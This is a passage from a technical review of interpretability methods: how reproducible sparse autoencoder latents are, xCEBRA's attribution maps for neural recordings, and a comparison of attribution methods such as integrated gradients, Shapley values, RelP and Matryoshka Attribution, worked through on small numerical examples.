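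No other encoder weights or offsets would solve this. For latent 1 to have the value 1 whether it occurs alone, with latent 2 or with latent 3, its encoder weights would have to be orthogonal to the directions of both other latents. Those two directions span the whole plane, so the weights would all be zero and the encoder would give the same value for every input. A search for the sparsest non-negative code, however, would find the right values.

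*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the best SAE recovers all features if they become so rare that two are almost never present at once, and if no two of their directions point partly the same way. Otherwise, the SAE can shrink features or lose them. Language models probably don't meet the first condition, since a sentence usually has many properties at once.

Dorrell notes that the choice of nonlinear function also helps determine which concepts an SAE can extract, but leaves such effects out of the theory. With k = 64, a TopK encoder has to drop the 65th concept in an input, however strong it is. JumpReLU instead gives each latent its own learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary.

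### Do separately trained SAEs agree?

If the data and the training method determined the latents, two SAEs that start from different random weights would learn the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

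By this measure the SAEs shared only 42 percent of their latents. Larger SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on the small model, and on average about 35 percent of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. So a clear interpretation isn't good evidence that another training run would produce the same latent.

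*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each latent reappears across 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. A latent counted as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder similarity to some latent there was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other 95 SAEs. This figure isn't directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because it ignores the encoder weights and comes from a different model and smaller SAEs.

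The average includes both stable and unstable latents. About 52 percent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the other SAEs, while about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and contributed less to the reconstruction. Removing them barely affected it, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

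More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. The type of encoder had a larger effect:

| Encoder | Average number of active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on the latents' values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

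Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between ReLU SAEs. Both groups found less agreement between TopK SAEs as k increased. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 5.3 percent of latents were unstable with k = 32 and 11.8 percent with k = 80. This fits the theory, in which recovery is easiest when few latents are active at once.

Stability doesn't prove that latents are correct, because a method can make the same mistake every time. Any SAE whose training favors the split latents in the four-neuron example will presumably find them with every seed. But instability is a clear warning. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, while automatic interpretability scores could still be high.

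Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that some latents fail to reappear because different SAEs divide up the same region of activity space in different ways. They tested this on artificial data with 100 true latents in 32 dimensions. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but the latents in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The plane itself was partly reproducible. The uniqueness theorem would lead us to expect this result, since many combinations of directions in a plane add up to the same vector and the spark condition therefore fails.

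This would mean that we can sometimes tell which neurons a group of latents writes to, but not which of those neurons belong to each latent. In GPT-2, the subspaces of unstable latents were similar across SAEs, but they had far more than two dimensions. Their effective rank, which measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that ambiguity within a shared subspace explains every unstable latent.

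Even matched latents may write to different neurons. Suppose that one latent writes only to neuron 1, and its counterpart has weights of 0.7 on neuron 1 and 0.71 on neuron 2. Their cosine similarity is 0.7, which is enough for a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses the same threshold. But the effective number of neurons is 1 for the first latent and 2 for its counterpart, which has half of its squared weight on a neuron that the first doesn't use. None of these studies compared the latents' lists of neurons, so their percentages probably overestimate how reproducible such a list would be.

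Latents with similar weights don't necessarily have similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore counts the pairs with similar decoder weights separately from those that pass a test on the network's output. In the image model DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Neurons that depend on a single latent

The results so far rely on activation sparsity, but connection sparsity of a particular form can also make latents identifiable. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) assumes that some observed variables depend on only one latent each. These variables are called anchor features in the paper, and in neural recordings we can call them anchor neurons. In the four-neuron example, neuron 3 is an anchor for s and neuron 2 for d, while neuron 1 depends on both.

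If we know the anchors, each one gives us a noisy and possibly distorted copy of its latent. The paper proves that the latents are then identifiable up to a separate transformation of each. For example, a model might return s³ instead of s, but not s + d. This is enough for tracing, because transforming a latent on its own doesn't change which neurons depend on it.

The paper also proves that the anchors can be found from the covariance between the observed variables. The idea is easiest to see in a linear case. If we add a fifth neuron to the example, with x₅ = 2s, then s has two anchors, neurons 3 and 5. Neuron 5's covariance with each of neurons 1, 2 and 4 is twice neuron 3's. Neuron 1 also contains d, and its covariances are not a constant multiple of neuron 3's. Its covariance with neuron 2 is 2.3 times neuron 3's, but its covariance with neuron 4 is only 1.2 times neuron 3's.

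Some recordings plausibly contain anchors, such as the prefrontal cells that respond only to a number or only to a decision. Where most cells have mixed selectivity, some latents may have no anchor. Under superposition, there are more latents than neurons, so not every latent can have one.

### Using time and measured behaviour

Recordings of behaving animals contain two further clues: successive moments resemble each other, and researchers often know what the animal was doing. *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE* (Zhou and Wei, 2020) uses behaviour as a label. Its model assumes that the latents' distribution changes with the label, and that spike counts follow a Poisson distribution whose rates depend on the latents. If the latents' distribution changes in enough different ways across labels, the model is identifiable up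 to a linear mixture of the (possibly transformed) latents.

Zhou and Wei admit that such assumptions can be hard to verify without knowing the true latents. For example, they fitted four latents to recordings from a monkey that reached in eight directions, but their theorem needs nine distinct labels if each latent's mean and variance can both depend on the label.

In their work on attribution maps, Schneider and colleagues ask which neurons each latent drives. Their method, xCEBRA, extends CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*. CEBRA gives similar latents in repeated runs and in different animals, but it doesn't trace them to neurons.

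xCEBRA assumes that groups of latent factors, z₁ to z_G, produce the recording. A group might be the two coordinates of an animal's position. Each group's next value depends only on its own current value, and small changes are more likely than large ones, as in a random walk. A function g turns the factors into the neurons' activity, x = g(z), with no noise added. This function must be injective, meaning different states of the factors never produce the same activity. Some groups correspond to variables the experimenter measured.

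The true attribution map is the Jacobian of g, written J_g, whose zeros mark the neurons that a factor doesn't drive.

**The loss.** An encoder f computes the latents from the neurons, with one part of its output for each group. For every reference moment x, training draws a positive example x⁺ that belongs with x and many negative examples x⁻ from random moments. The loss is the average of

Σᵢ [ −ψᵢ(x, xᵢ⁺) + log Σ exp ψᵢ(x, x⁻) ] + λ‖J_f(x)‖²

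Here ψᵢ measures how similar part i of the encoder's output is at two moments, and the inner sum runs over the negative examples. The loss is low if the encoder's output at each moment is similar to its output at the positive example and dissimilar to its output at random moments. For a group without a measured variable, the positive example is the next moment. For the other groups, the method takes a change in the measured variable from a random time, adds it to the current value, and uses the moment whose value is closest to the result as the positive example.

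The last term is the Jacobian penalty. J_f holds the derivatives of the latents with respect to the neurons, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their squares. Training starts with λ = 0 and then raises it as far as possible without making the rest of the loss worse.

The loss also shows whether a measured variable is related to the recording. Schneider and colleagues prove that if the variable is unrelated to the factors, the loss can't fall below the log of the number of negative examples.

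**From encoder to attribution map.** After training, xCEBRA estimates J_g with the pseudo-inverse of J_f, a matrix that undoes J_f as far as possible. Schneider and colleagues call this estimate the inverted neuron gradient. For neurons 1 to 3 of the running example, the encoder can compute s as x₁ − x₂ and d as x₂, as before, or s as (x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)/3 and d as (x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃)/3. Both encoders recover s and d exactly. The sum of the squared derivatives is 3 for the first encoder and 1.33 for the second, which reads all three neurons, so the penalty favours the second encoder.

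| Score for the latent s | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient, s = x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Inverted gradient, s = x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, s = (x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)/3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Inverted gradient, s = (x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃)/3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Inverting removes neuron 2, which helps to compute s but isn't driven by it. The penalty is needed to add neuron 3, because the inverse can't contain neurons that the encoder ignores. Connection sparsity in the encoder would therefore be harmful here. The penalty on absolute encoder weights that favours x₃ alone would remove neuron 1 from the map.

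The proof generalises this calculation. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when ψ equals, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between a moment's probability as a positive example and its probability as a random one. Under the assumed process, this ratio depends on how far the factors have moved. The encoder must therefore preserve distances between states of the factors, so it recovers them up to a linear map, f(g(z)) = Bz, where the matrix B mixes factors within a group but not between groups.

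Differentiating both sides gives J_f J_g = B. When there are more neurons than latents, many J_f satisfy this equation. The penalty selects the one with the smallest sum of squares, which is the pseudo-inverse of J_g B⁻¹. Taking the pseudo-inverse of that J_f gives J_g B⁻¹. Because B⁻¹ doesn't mix groups either, a neuron that a group doesn't drive still has a zero in J_g B⁻¹ for every latent in that group.

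The theorem determines which scores are zero, but not the sizes of the others. If a latent equals 2s instead of s, all its scores halve, and the theorem gives no way to choose between the two scales. Within a group, even which scores are zero can change. Suppose that s and d belonged to the same group and the encoder rotated them by 45 degrees. The scores of neurons 1, 2 and 3 would be 1.41, 0.71 and 0.71 for one latent and 0, 0.71 and −0.71 for the other. Neuron 1 would seem unrelated to the second latent, although both s and d drive it. Users of xCEBRA can therefore find out whether a cell depends on position, but they must supply more information to find out whether it depends on the east-west coordinate in particular.

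*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick, 2026) makes a similar distinction. Its theorem shows that individual latents can be recovered under stricter conditions, but the paper states that the theorem doesn't cover the loss CEBRA uses.

**Tests on artificial data.** Schneider and colleagues generated ten datasets of 100,000 samples with four to nine latents. In their illustration, one group of latents drives all 50 neurons and the other drives only 25. The task was to identify which neurons the second group drives. They measured success by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a real connection scores higher than a missing one, so guessing gives 50 percent.

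| Training | Plain gradient | Inverted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no penalty | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| Supervised, with penalty | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Contrastive with both groups, no penalty | 79.2% | 87.9% |
| Contrastive with both groups, with penalty (xCEBRA) | 88.0% | 98.2% |

A "supervised" network learned to predict the measured variable directly. Common attribution methods (Shapley values, integrated gradients and ablation) scored between 83 and 87 percent with xCEBRA's training. It is probably fairest to compare xCEBRA with the best alternative, the supervised network with the penalty, which makes its advantage about 5 points rather than 10.

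Inverting the gradient helps only when the model contains both groups of latents, because the inverse removes a neuron like neuron 2 by assigning its activity to another latent. If the encoder computes s alone, inverting only rescales the gradient. When the researchers instead traced the group without a measured variable, the inverted gradient scored 99.2 percent and the plain gradient 91.9 percent.

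These strong results show that the method works with limited data. But the data came from exactly the process that the theorem assumes, so the results don't show whether the method works when its assumptions are violated.

The number of latents needn't be known in advance. In a separate test with six true latents, Schneider and colleagues varied the number in the model and measured how well ten training runs agreed. When they trained the model on time alone, agreement rose from 80–85 percent with two latents to almost 100 percent with five or six, then fell as they added more.

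A more realistic test used a simulated animal with 400 neurons, split equally among place, grid, head-direction and speed cells. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced locations, so a model trained with position should select both grid and place cells. xCEBRA scored 99.9 percent, but several other combinations reached 100 percent, including the uninverted gradient of a supervised network with the Jacobian penalty. Without the penalty, that network scored 63.7 percent. The simulation therefore supports the penalty much more than inverting the gradient.

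Schneider and colleagues also applied xCEBRA to a recording from a rat that included 128 grid cells. They used 14 latents and tied four of them to the animal's position. Grid cells had higher attribution to position than other cells. This is encouraging, but the researchers report no accuracy for the attributions, and nobody knows the true map between latents and cells. Other cells may also depend on position, so a low score for one of them could be right or wrong.

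Real recordings also don't fully fit the assumptions. Nerve cells are noisy, but x = g(z) has no noise term, though xCEBRA did well in simulations with added noise. Factors that have no latent in the model may also drive the recorded cells. Finally, requiring g to be injective rules out superposition, because a continuous function can't represent more freely varying factors than there are neurons without giving some different states the same neural activity.

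Finally, estimated scores are never exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold. Schneider and colleagues suggest counting a neuron as connected if its score is above average. This works well when a fair share of the neurons are unconnected, but if a latent drove every neuron, the rule would still exclude those with below-average scores.

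## How do attribution methods divide a latent's activity among neurons?

Attribution methods score how much each neuron contributes to a latent at a given moment. Most take a trained encoder and divide the value it computes among the neurons. Researchers also use these methods to trace a network's output to its internal units, with the output in place of the latent. xCEBRA's inverted gradient instead estimates which neurons a factor drives.

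The methods disagree even about a latent with only two neurons:

z = max(0, 2a + b − 1)

Suppose both neurons have activity 1, so z = 2. Most methods compare this with a baseline, a reference state that represents the neurons' absence. With a baseline of a = b = 0, z = 0, so the change to explain is 2.

| Method | Score of a | Score of b | Sum | Cost for N neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight times activity | 2 | 1 | 3 | none |
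| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 backward pass |
| Single-neuron ablation | 2 | 1 | 3 | N forward passes |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2ᴺ forward passes, or a sample |
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | usually 5 to 300 backward passes |
| Relevance propagation (RelP) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 backward pass |

A forward pass computes the latent once, and a backward pass computes its derivatives with respect to all neurons at once.

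### Weights, gradients and ablation

The simplest score is a neuron's encoder weight times its activity:

scoreᵢ = wᵢxᵢ

This accounts for the whole weighted sum except the offset of −1, which belongs to neither neuron. It works only if a single layer of weights connects the neurons to the latent. For deeper encoders, gradient times input replaces the weight with a derivative:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ∂F/∂xᵢ

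Here F is the value we want to explain, x is the observed activity and x′ is the baseline. Researchers who study language models call this attribution patching when the baseline comes from a second prompt. At a = b = 1 the derivatives of z are 2 and 1, the same as the weights.

The result depends on where we take the derivative. At the baseline the latent is off, so both derivatives are 0. The derivative can also be 0 at the observed point, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows with the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x). This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input. For the same reason, derivatives can't show which neurons are keeping a latent off.

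Ablation replaces one neuron's activity with its baseline value and measures the change:

scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to xᵢ′)

Removing a lowers z from 2 to 0, and removing b lowers it from 2 to 1. These drops of 2 and 1 match gradient times input only because neither removal pushes the weighted sum, including the offset, below zero. If the offset were −1.5, z would be 1.5 and removing a would lower it by 1.5, but gradient times input for a would still be 2.

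The two ablation scores add up to 3 because each neuron's effect on z depends on the other. Alone, a raises z to 1 and b leaves it at 0. Together they raise it to 2, so one unit of activity requires both neurons, and ablation counts that unit twice. Switching on one neuron at a time from the baseline would instead give scores of 1 and 0, which leave out the shared unit.

Ablation also requires choosing a replacement value for the neuron's activation. Zero is simple, but the neuron may never be at zero when the others are active. The neuron's average activation is less extreme. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, take the value from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence with two names swapped, so that each component is set to a value it actually has on some input. The scores then account only for what differs between the two inputs.

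### Shapley values and integrated gradients

Shapley values, which come from game theory, combine the two ways of removing and adding neurons. We switch the neurons on one after another, record how much each one changes F, and average over all possible orders:

scoreᵢ = (1/N!) Σ [F(S and i) − F(S)]

The sum runs over the orders in which the neurons can be switched on. S is the set of neurons that come before i, and neurons not yet switched on stay at the baseline. If a comes first, each neuron adds 1. If b comes first, it adds nothing and a then adds 2. Averaged over the two orders, a adds 1.5 and b adds 0.5, so each neuron's share is what it adds alone plus half of the one unit that requires both.

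Twenty neurons have about a million subsets to evaluate, so users normally sample some orderings of the neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that many mixtures of observed and baseline values may be unlike anything in the training data.

They propose integrated gradients instead, which move all neurons from the baseline to their observed values at the same time and average the derivatives along the way:

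scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

In the example, a and b both equal t, so the weighted sum is 3t − 1. The latent is off for the first third of the path, where the derivatives are 0, and on for the other two thirds, where they are 2 and 1. The scores are therefore 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and 1 × 2/3 = 0.67.

In practice, users approximate the integral by taking the derivatives at evenly spaced points. With 5 points, the example's scores are 1.6 and 0.8, which add up to 2.4 instead of 2. With 20 points, they are 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to 2.1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they recommend checking the total each time.

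The baseline often matters more than the number of points. With a baseline of a = b = 0.5, the latent is on along the whole path, and all the methods that use a baseline give 1 and 0.5. They disagreed before because the path crossed the latent's threshold. In Schneider and colleagues' artificial recordings, Shapley values for a supervised encoder with a Jacobian penalty scored 89.2 percent at identifying the connected neurons when the baseline came from shuffled data, and 84.9 percent when it was zero.

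Integrated gradients can also be unstable. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write that imperceptible changes to an image can drastically change its attribution map without changing the network's prediction. They say this happens because deep networks have irregular derivatives. An SAE's encoder has only one layer, and its derivatives change only when a latent switches on or off, so the problem is more serious for deep encoders and for tracing a network's output.

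The original method covers only a function's inputs, so tracing an output to neurons in the middle of a network requires extending it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* compares three extensions. The first, conductance, moves the network's input along the path and multiplies each derivative by the neuron's change at that step. The second averages the derivatives, then multiplies by the neuron's total change. The third moves the neuron itself along the path, as if it were an input. Only conductance follows the original definition, but it and the second extension performed almost identically in one comparison.

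### What it means for scores to add up

Shapley values and integrated gradients both have the summation property:

Σ scoreᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this completeness, a word that has a different meaning for circuits. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), the property lets us interpret each score as a share of the change in F, so we can say, for example, that neuron a accounts for two thirds of z. We can't interpret ablation scores this way, because the shares would add up to 150 percent.

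Even when the summation property holds, a neuron's score can differ from the effect of removing it. Removing b lowers z by 1, but b's score is 0.67 with integrated gradients and 0.5 with Shapley values. The property also allows many different divisions. Myana and colleagues divide each change in F along the path in proportion to exp(gᵢ²/τ), where gᵢ is the derivative and users choose τ. With τ = 3, a and b get about 1.46 and 0.54. The scores approach 1 and 1 as τ grows, and 2 and 0 as it shrinks, but they always total 2. Even a third neuron with no weight on the latent would get a score of 0.32 with τ = 3, and the total would still be 2.

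Three further requirements exclude some of these divisions. A neuron with no effect on F must get a score of zero. If F is a weighted sum of two functions, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). Any two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores (implementation invariance). *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) cites a theorem that any method that meets these requirements and has the summation property must be a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Path methods integrate the derivatives along a route from the baseline to the observed activity. Integrated gradients use the straight line, and Shapley values average over routes that change one neuron at a time.

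It seems reasonable to require equal scores for neurons that play identical roles. Integrated gradients are the only single-path method that always meets this condition, but Shapley values, which average over paths, meet it too. The two methods can still give different scores. Suppose that F is the smaller of two neurons' activities, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller activity all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each neuron 0.5, because F stays at zero until both are active. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

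### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the value to be explained backward through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If we divide z = 2 in the ratio of 2 to 1 and give nothing to the offset, the scores are 1.33 and 0.67. For a single ReLU latent that is off at a zero baseline, this division always matches integrated gradients, without following a path.

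The methods can disagree when a network has more layers. For positive inputs, max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂) and max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂) are the same function. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both equal 1. Proportional division gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first version but 2 and −1 for the second, whereas integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. Sundararajan and colleagues use this example to criticise relevance propagation. Their criticism is strongest when we care only about which function a network computes. It is weaker when we want to know how the network computes that function, because only the second version contains a unit for x₁ − 1.

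Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted the idea to transformers:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) ρᵢ

Here ρᵢ replaces the derivative. One way to compute it is to treat some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass, leaving the forward pass unchanged. These parts include the divisors in normalisation layers, the attention weights (which determine how much each word draws on the others), and the factor by which an activation function multiplies its input.

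The activation function SiLU multiplies its input u by the logistic function σ(u). When u = 2, σ(u) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Gradient times input gives 2.18, because the gradient also includes the change in σ(u) with u. If we freeze σ(u) at 0.88, the score is 1.76, which matches the output. For ReLU, freezing makes no difference because the factor is constant at 1 while the unit is on. RelP therefore gives 2 and 1 for the latent in the example.

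Products need a separate rule. If a unit multiplies 2 by 3, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. The half rule halves each score to 3, which corrects the total. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* proves that the scores then keep the same total from layer to layer, so RelP has the summation property without integration. But the proof covers only layers without offsets. In the example with an offset, the total is right only if we count the offset's −1 as a third score.

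Freezing the attention weights leaves out a neuron's effect on which words the model attends to. A related method, AttnLRP, also passes relevance through the attention weights. Users of relevance propagation therefore have to choose which effects to count, much as users of integrated gradients have to choose a path.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well RelP predicts the effect of actually replacing activity. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, whom the model has to name. In GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores for the outputs of MLP layers had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP computes these scores with one backward pass. However, they added up the scores over all the coordinates of each output, so the test doesn't show that the scores of single neurons are right.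 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies RelP to neurons.

### When latents compete

The example so far has only one latent. In a TopK encoder, a neuron can also switch a latent off by increasing another latent's weighted sum. Suppose that k = 1 and a second latent has the weighted sum 3c. When neuron c has activity 0.5, the second latent's sum is 1.5, so the encoder keeps the first latent and z is still 2. If c rises to 1, the second latent's sum becomes 3 and z drops to 0.

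The methods disagree much more about this latent. With c = 0.5 and a baseline of zero for all three neurons, they give these scores:

| Method | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Single-neuron ablation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley values | 1.33 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |

Ablation now gives b the same score as a. Without b, the latent's weighted sum falls to 1, so the latent loses to the rival and switches off. Only Shapley values give neuron c a negative score, because c suppresses the latent when a is on and b is off. Gradients don't reflect the competition, since a very small change in c doesn't change which latent wins.

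Integrated gradients scores don't add up to the change in z here. The latent overtakes its rival two thirds of the way along the path, which makes z jump from 0 to 1. No derivative captures the jump, so the scores add up to only half of the change. Using more points along the path wouldn't help, because the proof that the scores add up requires a continuous function. JumpReLU latents cause the same problem, since they jump from zero to their threshold when they switch on.

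We can avoid the jumps by attributing the latent's weighted sum as it stands before the encoder selects the k largest. This is reasonable if we want to know how strong the evidence for a feature is, but it doesn't explain why the latent is active while other latents aren't.

### Choosing a set of neurons

Often the scores are only a means of choosing neurons. Researchers keep those with the highest scores, which form a circuit, and ablate the rest. If F(C) is the value when only the neurons in C keep their activity, two measures describe how good the choice is:

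faithfulness = (F(C) − F(none)) / (F(all) − F(none))

completeness = (F(all except C) − F(none)) / (F(all) − F(none))

Faithfulness is the fraction of the latent's activity that remains when we keep only the circuit, and should be 1. Completeness is the fraction that remains when we remove only the circuit, and should be 0. In the example with one latent, the circuit {a} has a faithfulness of 0.5 and a completeness of 0, because a alone produces half of the latent's activity and the latent can't be active without a. The circuit {b} has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 0.5.

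Learned masks search for a good set directly. Each neuron gets a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1, which mixes its observed activity with the baseline:

mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)xᵢ′

Training adjusts the masks to minimise a loss plus λ times the sum of the masks. Suppose the loss is (2 − z)² and each mask ends up at either 0 or 1. The total is 2λ with both neurons kept, 1 + λ with only a, and 4 with neither. It is lowest with both neurons if λ is below 1, with only a if λ is between 1 and 3, and with neither if λ is above 3. Unlike ablation scores, masks account for how neurons act together. But users have to retrain the masks for each value of λ, and they get a selection of neurons rather than a share for each one.

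### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, remove the need for λ by learning a ranking that works for circuits of every size. Each component has a score sᵢ, which starts at zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number k of components to keep and computes the masks

mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c)

where c is the number that makes the masks add up to k. It then mixes each component's activity with its value on a counterfactual input, computes the loss and adjusts the scores. Raising k raises every mask, so the sets for different k are nested like Russian dolls.

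With two neurons, k is always 1 and both masks start at 0.5. The weighted sum is then 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, so the latent is on and its derivatives are 2 and 1. The first step compares each derivative with the average, 1.5. If the aim is to keep z high, the score of a rises and the score of b falls by the same amount. Under plain gradient descent, the scores always add up to zero. They therefore lack the summation property and have no natural unit, so only their order is meaningful. Arora and colleagues argue, partly for this reason, that an impossibility theorem about integrated gradients doesn't apply to their method.

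The method is closely related to integrated gradients, though. With many components, the average first step under gradient descent is proportional to integrated gradients minus their mean, except that each point t on the path is weighted by 6t(1 − t), which favours the middle of the path. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the masks already suppress low-ranked components, so the derivatives reflect how the remaining components work without them.

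Arora and colleagues tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues created to compare attribution methods. Its circuit track has tasks such as arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The components are attention heads, whole MLP layers and the connections between them. F is the difference between the model's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the counterfactual input. The benchmark computes faithfulness for circuits that contain from 0.1 to 100 percent of the model and combines the results in two ways:

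CPR = ∫ faithfulness dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − faithfulness| dk

Here k is the fraction of the model in the circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better, for finding components that help the model succeed. It recommends the circuit-model distance (CMD), where 0 is best, for explaining everything the model does on a task, including its mistakes.

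In Mueller and colleagues' comparison, a version of integrated gradients for connections performed best overall. It sometimes beat measuring the exact effect of each connection separately. On one task in Qwen-2.5, exact measurement had a CMD of 0.49, compared with 0.02 for this version of integrated gradients (lower is better). Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples for exact measurement because it is slow, but they also note that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

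Matryoshka Attribution came first on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. Its average CPR for connections was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and it led for every combination of model and task. This is strong evidence that the method finds components that promote the right answer. It doesn't show that the circuits behave like the full model, which has a faithfulness of 1, because faithfulness can rise far above 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. An average CPR of 5.6 implies a CMD of at least 4.6, much worse than the roughly 0.7 for a random ranking.

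The gain comes from updating the scores during training. For heads and layers, the average CPR on validation data was 2.06 with 500 training steps and 2.30 with 5,000. Without the updates it was 1.33, about the same as the 1.30 for integrated gradients with 10 points. Ablating components one at a time took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task and did worse. Starting from the counterfactual state and restoring one component at a time was hardly better than a random ranking, perhaps because most components, like neuron b, do little on their own.

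Arora and colleagues also ranked individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, treating each neuron at each word position as a separate component. Adam's usual settings worked poorly because Adam rescales its steps, which can remove the difference between important and unimportant neurons. Increasing a small constant in Adam's divisor from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² solved the problem.

CPR gives little weight to small circuits, so the evaluation also used a measure called compactness, which records how often a circuit still favors the right answer and gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every type of component, including neurons and SAE latents. On compactness, it was ahead of integrated gradients for some types and slightly behind for others, so its advantage is much smaller when the goal is a short list of neurons.

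## What goes wrong when many neurons drive a latent together?

When a latent is a weighted sum of its neurons, the methods in the last section all give each neuron a score equal to its weight times its change in activity, as long as they use the same baseline. They start to disagree when one neuron's effect depends on the others. Even when they agree, correlations between neurons can make the scores misleading.

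### Conjunction and redundancy

Suppose that three neurons, a, b and c, all have activity 1, and that three latents read them:

all three needed: z = max(0, a + b + c − 2)

any one enough: z = min(1, a + b + c)

any two enough: z = min(1, max(0, a + b + c − 1))

Each latent equals 1 now and 0 when all the neurons are silent. By symmetry, the three neurons always get the same score:

| Score of each neuron | All three needed | Any one enough | Any two enough |
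|---|---|---|---|
| Silencing it alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switching it on alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The first latent is a conjunction, so silencing any one neuron abolishes it. The neurons drive the second latent redundantly, so silencing one changes nothing. The second latent's gradient is also zero, because the sum of 3 is far above the ceiling of 1. An experimenter who silenced one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the second latent depends on none of them.

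Methods with the summation property avoid this mistake because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, at least one input must get a non-zero score whenever the output differs from its baseline value. But Shapley values and integrated gradients give one third in every case, so they can't distinguish an indispensable neuron from one with two substitutes.

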